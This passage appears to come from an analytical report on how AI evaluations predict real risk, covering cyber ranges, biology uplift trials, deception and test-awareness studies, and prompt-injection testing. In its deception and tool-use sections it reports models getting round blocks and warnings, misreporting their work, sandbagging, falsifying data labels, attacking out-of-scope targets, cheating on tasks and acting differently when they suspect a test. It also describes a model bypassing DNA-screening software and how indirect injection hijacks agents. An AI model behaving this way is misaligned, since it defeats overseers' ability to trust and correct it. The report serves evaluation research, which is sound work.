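The more direct test would use copies of real company networks, made with their owners' permission and sealed off from the internet. Evaluators would have several models with known range scores attack the copies, and give professional human testers the same task for comparison. Range results would be good predictors if models that did better on the ranges also did better on the copies, and if success rates were similar after accounting for defences. If a model that had solved Zero Energy repeatedly failed against ordinary company networks, AISI's simulation would be missing something important.

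Records of real attacks would be a final check if investigators noted which model the attackers used and whether they needed it. According to the NCSC's forecast, models comparable to Astra should be available to anyone during 2027. Before then, evaluators could predict which kinds of network such models will break into, and how often. If attackers have the models and those break-ins don't happen, even at organisations that have not improved their defences, the range scores will have made the danger look greater than it was.

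## Biology: whether scores show what a novice could do in a laboratory

Evaluators test biological ability with safe substitutes, which range from quizzes to harmless laboratory work. The results conflict. In 2025, models that outscored most virologists on a written test gave novices no measurable advantage in completing a laboratory workflow. How reassuring this is depends on how large an effect the laboratory trial could have detected and how much models have improved since.

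### From quizzes to the bench

Developers rely heavily on sets of questions with known answers. In 2025 these made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The main advantage of these question sets is that anyone can compare the results across companies and over time. One of the hardest, World-Class Bio from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

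SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work. Its 322 questions focus on troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and what to do about it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. With five statements, a random guess would be right once in 32 tries on average, so a score of 50% is far above chance.

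The specialists who set the expert baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). This shows that a model can give better quick advice than most specialists, but not that it could replace a specialist over months of work.

Agent tasks test whether a model can do a biologist's computer work, not just answer questions about it. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting past the software that screens DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. A model may score well on them mainly because it is good at programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outperformed experts most consistently at coding, while experts were most competitive on the screening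 task, which demanded biological creativity.

Uplift studies add a person who tries to use the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most published uplift studies, people planned procedures or looked up information. An expert can judge whether a written plan looks sound, but not whether its author has the skill to carry it out. Many of these studies also had only eight to ten participants.

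Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study of 57 novices, also entirely on computers. Participants worked on eight sets of biological problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to leading mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

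But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some of the measured uplift may have come from novices passing on a model's answers, which works for a quiz but not for an experiment. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every uplift study test people alone, the model alone and the two together, so that readers can see when this is happening.

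### SecureBio's results for two OpenAI models

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 during one week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. On four question sets, the later version scored between 52% and 65%, outscoring every expert who had taken them except one who had answered only two questions.

The results on agent tasks were less conclusive. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on ABC-Bench but did not set a record. On ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio had few complete attempts to judge.

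Refusals make a capability score hard to interpret. Counting them as failures understates what the model can do, but excluding them may leave a set of unusually easy questions. For example, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but only after SecureBio excluded the questions Opus 4 refused, which made up more than 90% of the test. Some of GPT-5.5's refusals also contained part of the answer, so deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgement.

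GPT-5.5 still had its trained refusals when its filters were turned off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June, SecureBio tested both the launch version and a variant without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that in most attempts at the DNA-screening task, the variant found a known way past one commercial system, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task outright.

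GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. After the model's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. OpenAI therefore couldn't dismiss the high knowledge scores on the grounds that the model would refuse such prompts.

### The trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI.

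Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

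Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person isn't evidence that AI either helped or hindered them.

Other results showed some signs of a benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group.

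Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. AI most likely helped a little, but it may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

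### What a trial of this size can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and detecting a real difference takes far more people when successes are rare.

A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

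n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The two z values set the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of missing a real effect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that exists, they are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 320.

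This assumes a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and would require about 250 people per group, still more than three times as many as they had. They calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The number needed falls quickly for larger effects. These figures assume a 6.6% success rate without AI and a two-sided test:

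| True uplift | Success rate with AI | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 1,090 | 1,800 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 320 | 530 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 100 | 165 |
| 5 times | 33% | 32 | 53 |

Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to have 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. Hong's trial was large enough to detect an effect of that size. Its 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make these novices five times as likely to finish, but it does not rule out a doubling.

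How much uplift would be dangerous is a separate question. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters put the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A smaller uplift could still matter if many people tried to cause an outbreak.

Dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it can also mislead in small studies. If nobody succeeds without AI but someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. But if 6.6% of novices can succeed unaided, a control group of ten has a 50% chance of producing no successes, so the warning could easily be a false alarm.

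### Why quiz scores and bench results differ

One explanation is tacit skill, the know-how that people gain by doing a task rather than reading about it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical terms. The result surprised forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

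But tacit skill doesn't explain the pattern well. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on it, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seemed to help most with this task. DNA assembly went worse, partly because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Better models could avoid such mistakes even if participants' manual skills stayed the same.

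Another explanation is that the novices used AI poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. Models alone also often beat novices using models, which supports this explanation. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have been enough. This doesn't show what weeks of practice or better software would have achieved.

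The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the trial, and no comparable bench trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Higher quiz scores since then are weak evidence of greater uplift, because models already outscored most virologists when the trial found no clear benefit. Stronger evidence would be that newer models no longer make the mistakes that held participants back. GPT-5.6 Sol's strong results on agent tasks make that plausible, but nobody has tested the model with novices at the bench.

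The conditions of the trial could have biased the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project, which made their work easier than a real attempt. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study between sessions and couldn't ask another person for help.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that studying novices is a mistake because AI will make experts dangerous first. SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks, though the model still needed human judgement. According to METR's post, a trial with experts would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

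### Outside review of a developer's conclusion

With so little laboratory evidence, developers have to rely on expert judgement. Anthropic did so when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for a model that can substitute for a world-leading specialist.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent commentary, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Most of it is subjective assessment by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability. They estimate that the people it was compared with had two to ten times its resources, and suggest that Anthropic show how the score changes with a larger budget.

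Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological assessment, although it had given outsiders access to the model to assess other risks. As an example of what could be done, they cite SecureBio's review of another recent Anthropic risk report, an arrangement in which the assessor sees the non-public data behind the company's judgement, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusions.

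A review of this kind examines the whole argument, as supporters of safety cases want, and can show whether a company has hidden or misread its evidence. But if nobody has run a bench trial with the new model, even a reviewer with full access to the company's files cannot tell how much the model helps people in a laboratory.

The reviewer would also need to check whether safeguards work as described. Anthropic discovered that its biological filters had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An automated search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably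 have got a job with one of its contractors.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

A new trial could test the competing explanations by comparing three groups of novices. The first would have only the internet. The second would have current models and a few hours of training, as in 2025. The third would have the same models, several weeks of practice and the best available tools.

If neither AI group did better than the internet group, tacit skill would become a more convincing explanation, and quiz scores would be a poor guide to what novices can do. If only the practised group did better, the 2025 participants had probably not learned to use AI well enough. If both AI groups did better by a similar amount, the age of the models would be the most likely reason for the earlier result.

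The trial would need about 960 people to detect a doubling from 6.6% in either AI group. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, so a trial of that size would cost about $12 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants. The total would probably be lower, since METR's post says most of the costs are fixed. It also says skilled organisers are harder to find than money.

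The bigger problem is how long trials take. Four people worked on the 2025 trial for more than a year, and the results came out almost six months after the last session. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight weeks it ran. A single laboratory testing about 150 people at a time would need seven eight-week rounds to test 960 people. At the 2025 rate, another 28 models would appear in those 56 weeks. Several laboratories working in parallel could finish much sooner.

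Researchers could also make the tasks easier. If 20% of the internet group could finish them, a trial would need only about 79 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate. The researchers would then have to show that success on the easier tasks predicts success on the harder ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Full trials would then be needed only as occasional checks or when the estimate was worryingly high. But fitting the formula would require trial results from several generations of models, and so far there has been only one large laboratory trial.

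METR's post proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, with benchmarks used between trials. Developers would build and test their safeguards before a trial showed that they were needed. The post accepts that a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse was unlikely and it could tighten a model's safeguards later. The developer of an open model can't do that after release, so it would need the trial results beforehand.

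## Deception: whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour elsewhere

Cyber and biology tests mostly measure capability, whereas deception tests mostly measure propensity. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use, and leading models recognise tests increasingly often. A low rate of deception in a system card could therefore mean that the model rarely deceives, or that it recognised the test.

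### Lying, covert action and sandbagging

Lying means stating something one believes to be false, so a test of lying has to establish what the model believes. Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA only check whether answers are correct, which helps explain why scores on them rise with general ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated lying from error.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers first gave the model a reason to state something false, in a realistic piece of writing such as a press statement. They then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. The model's "belief" is simply the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions provided a further check. Another model then extracted the figure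 or claim from each response, so that a program could compare them:

- lie: statement ≠ belief
- error: belief ≠ truth.

A model that consistently gives the poverty rate as 8%, including in the press statement, is wrong but honest. If it gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 8% in the statement, it has lied.

The leading models of early 2025 lied often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%, and no model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). A developer therefore couldn't raise its MASK score just by training a larger model.

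A good MASK score still has limits. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model that dodges every question scores as well as one that answers candidly. The benchmark also doesn't cover deception by omission. It tests single pieces of writing, and an agent in the middle of a long task may behave differently, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires partly applies to MASK too.

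Tests of covert action give an agent a task and check whether it breaks a rule or misreports what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several. In one, an automatic reviewer blocks a command, and testers check whether the model tries to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another, the model meets a warning such as an access error. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A third test checks whether the model's final report on a coding task makes misleading claims, such as describing checks it never ran. Sol did this four times as often as Astra. Only the third test directly measures deception, since a model can try to get round a block or warning openly, so a scorecard that combined all three into one "deception" grade would also count open disobedience.

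Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a problem for capability tests because it looks the same as a lack of ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could underperform without detection when researchers told it to, but this is little evidence of whether the model would do so unprompted. Transformer reported that OpenAI also acknowledged it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. When Astra did slightly worse on some biological tests in November 2026, thezvi wondered about sandbagging in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but it could not be confirmed or ruled out from the scores alone.

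### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness by showing nine leading models a total of 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

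Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. They also found two flaws in the earlier method. First, a question that brought out one model's awareness could work poorly on another, so using the same questions for all models understated some scores by up to 0.08. Second, every model that judged the "real" transcripts rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so rankings of awareness can depend on which models' conversations the researchers collected.

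A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. Researchers therefore also search the reasoning a model writes before it answers for remarks that it may be in a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat these remarks as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. They treat success at telling test transcripts from others when asked as closer to an upper bound.

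Recent system cards report spontaneous awareness in several ways:

| Model | Setting | Share of runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replays of its staff's coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same replays | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, same level of reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
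| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audits | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same audits | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same audits | 43% |

Rates of awareness of being tested can't be compared across settings. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, counted remarks in the models' written reasoning. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, and counted a run only if awareness seemed to affect a specific choice. Within each setting, though, the newer model showed more awareness. OpenAI reported a further rise with GPT-6.2 Astra.

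How often a model remarks on being tested can also depend on the type of test. The developer of Beam, a 2026 model, compared the rate of such remarks in safety tests with the rate in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates, except on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusals. It warned that a model may be aware it is being tested without saying so.

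### Why awareness can raise or lower a score

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training models against covert action reduced it, but that the trained models also recognised tests more often. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment but remarked on tests much more than earlier models. In both cases, better recognition of tests might explain part of the improvement.

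An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of runs when they don't recognise a test and in 1% when they do. The older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 80%. Then

measured rate = (share recognised × 1%) + (share not recognised × 10%).

The older model would misbehave in 8.2% of tests (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%) and the newer one in 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). The system card would show misbehaviour falling by about two-thirds, even though both models would misbehave about 10% of the time in real use, as long as neither mistook it for a test.

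*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that looked most artificial may also have been easier to handle safely. The researchers saw no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it.

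Experiments that directly change whether a model thinks it is being tested give better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice called it very tentative. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from suspecting one.

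Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' scores on OpenAI's test of respecting warnings with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

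The models' success depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match tests with real cases.

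*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two suspicions a model can have, which helps explain why test results can be wrong in different directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake, and so look more dangerous than it is in real use. If it thinks instead that someone is testing its alignment, it may behave unusually well and look safer than it is. When a scorecard gives only one figure for "evaluation awareness", readers can't tell which way to adjust the result.

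A model may also be wrong when it believes its environment is simulated. In the simulated cyber challenges that AISI gave Astra, the model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and it often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. That is not a good reason to dismiss the attacks, because in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they took harmful actions in the real world.

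### Separating better behaviour from better recognition

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the tested model's surroundings, and rebuilt it to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the simulation ran ordinary tasks, even the best model could correctly distinguish it from UK AISI's own records of Claude Code only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

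The same models could still recognise the sabotage tests because the task was unusual, even in a realistic setting. It put an AI system in charge of research that might change or replace it. This matters less if models will meet the same tasks in real use, because they would then suspect a test there too. But evaluators often want to test rare, high-stakes situations before anyone puts a model in them.

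Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or GPT-5. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. The researchers called this initial evidence and acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic automatically. At each step of a test, one model proposed several possible actions by the simulated user or tools, and a copy of the model under test criticised them and picked the most lifelike. The researchers then showed the model under test a finished test beside a real conversation and asked which looked more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the test half the time. The new method raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test from 10%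 to 26%, but the rate rose only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

More realistic tests also brought out different behaviour. Ratings of concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the cruder tests, the simulated user often announced a harmful aim and Sonnet 4.6 refused. It was more likely to go along with the harm in the realistic tests, where the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the cruder tests was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic tests seldom gave it a reason to take. Greater realism therefore reduced suspicion but also partly changed what the test measured, which makes it harder to attribute a change in the score to awareness of being tested.

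A second approach starts from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split that uneven would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand times.

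But the replays were imperfect copies. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real ending from two, it chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that perfect realism would give. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. To check whether this could explain the improvement, OpenAI removed every task on which either model had shown such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

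Open suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the check could not remove cases in which a model recognised the replay but did not write that it had. The monitor also judged misbehaviour partly by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags may therefore have occurred because misbehaviour was harder to detect. Replays also can't show how a model would handle situations that past users never created.

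Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing internal patterns linked to awareness changed safety-related behaviour. In principle, a developer could repeat a test with these patterns suppressed and see how much worse the model behaves. Suppressing them might also disturb something else, such as general caution, so the developer would need to compare the result with the effects of unrelated changes to the model.

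Anthropic has examined internal activity in recent models, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 system card does not estimate how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Awareness seemed to affect a choice in 43% of audits, but the card does not say whether those choices became better or worse. Readers therefore have reason to doubt the score, but they cannot correct it without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

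### What a clean record can rule out

Even if a model never recognised a test, a run of good results would leave room for rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of test runs, if none of them failed. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million uses. Evaluators would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

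Evaluation awareness weakens the bound further. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs in which it does not recognise the test provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. If it recognises the test in a share a of the n runs, the bound rises to about 3/[n(1 − a)].

| Clean runs | Most cases per million uses if the model recognises no tests | If it recognises half | If it recognises 90% |
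|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If the model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would give a bound.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 1,700 per million. Apollo also ran a version in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. An evaluator who saw only the second version would have put the rate below 150 per million. The rate in the first version, which differed only in its prompt, was more than ten times that bound. Repeating one scenario thousands of times narrows the estimate for that scenario but provides little information about others, so a scorecard should report the number of distinct scenarios as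 well as the number of runs.

### How much confidence the results deserve

GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's task, more than 200 times Astra's rate of 0.17%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given its high awareness and the short testing period. OpenAI was more confident and called Astra better aligned than Sol, though it revised the system card six days after release to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

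Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the specific settings of the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in an open statement, writing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

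But Mallen also thinks some findings are very meaningful. He sees "pretty strong evidence" that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing it to serve a very long-term goal beyond the task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research non-profit, considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Ahlqvist and colleagues judge that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic maintained that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

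These views can be reconciled. Evaluators have seen models misbehave in many tests, often with their reasoning visible, and the models were mostly cutting corners to finish the task. Models that hid long-term plans by behaving perfectly whenever they suspected a test would be unlikely to fail so many tests that they recognise. This is good evidence about current models' usual motives, but much weaker evidence about how often a particular model will misreport its work in an unfamiliar setting. It also becomes weaker as models grow more selective about when they misbehave. Fable 5.2's response to a single added line may be an early sign of this selectivity.

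Failures on deception tests deserve more trust than passes, as they do on capability tests. For deception tests, this is because a test may miss behaviour that the model shows only elsewhere. Failures should also be interpreted with some care, since Hsu and Arnesen's six models all did worse under test than in real use.

### Checking predictions against real use

The most direct way to settle the question is to repeat Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with more models and behaviours, and fix the predictions in advance. Before release, a developer would publish how often it expects the model to misreport its work, ignore a warning or exceed its permissions in a specified kind of use. After release, it would measure those rates in a random sample of real traffic. People would check a share of the cases the automated monitor passed as well as those it flagged. Outsiders would need access to the sample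 to confirm the result.

If the tests ranked models in the same order as real use did, they would be a sound basis for comparing models, even if the rates differed. If the gap between test and real use were also about the same for every model, evaluators could correct for it. Hsu and Arnesen found gaps ranging from 10.2 to 37.4 points, which suggests that a single correction would not work yet.

Developers could measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without a cue that reveals the test, and by changing the internal patterns linked to that awareness. If behaviour stayed much the same, rising awareness would matter far less. The second Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

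Neither method would reveal a model that misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes situations, because ordinary traffic contains too few of them. Researchers can instead plant a hidden tendency in some models, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask evaluators who don't know which is which to find them. Anthropic ran a similar blind exercise in 2025 with a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. The share of planted tendencies that evaluators find is a direct estimate of their detection rate, though a tendency that arose by itself during training might be harder to find.

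## Tool use: whether a score measures the model or its surroundings

An agent's score on a tool-use test depends on the model, the harness, the task and the grader (the program or person that decides whether the agent succeeded). Evaluators can therefore change a score substantially without changing the model. Many tool-use scorecards also put results about quite different dangers side by side.

### Ability, hijacking and scope

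Tool-use tests check whether an agent can do the task, whether hostile text in what it reads can redirect it, and whether it stays within what the user asked for. An agent that books the right flight may still obey an instruction hidden on a hotel's web page or open private files without permission.

METR's software tasks test what an agent can do. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for testing financial trades without losing any of its functions, which takes human programmers about eight hours. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark tests whether hostile text can redirect an agent. The Reward Hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to finish ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google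 DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Cheating is only one way to go beyond a user's instructions, so a low cheating rate does not show that an agent would, for example, leave other people's files alone.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's request and the contents of web pages, emails and files as text, and has to judge which parts to obey. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the model but leaves instructions where an agent will find them. The share of runs that end in a hijacking is a product:

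hijack rate = (share of runs in which the agent reads the hostile text) × (share of those in which it obeys).

Suppose two agents are each hijacked in 5% of runs. The first reads the hostile text in every run and obeys it 5% of the time. The second usually fails before it reaches the text, so it reads it in only a quarter of its runs and obeys it in 20% of those. A better harness could raise the second agent's hijack rate to 20% by helping it reach the text in every run.

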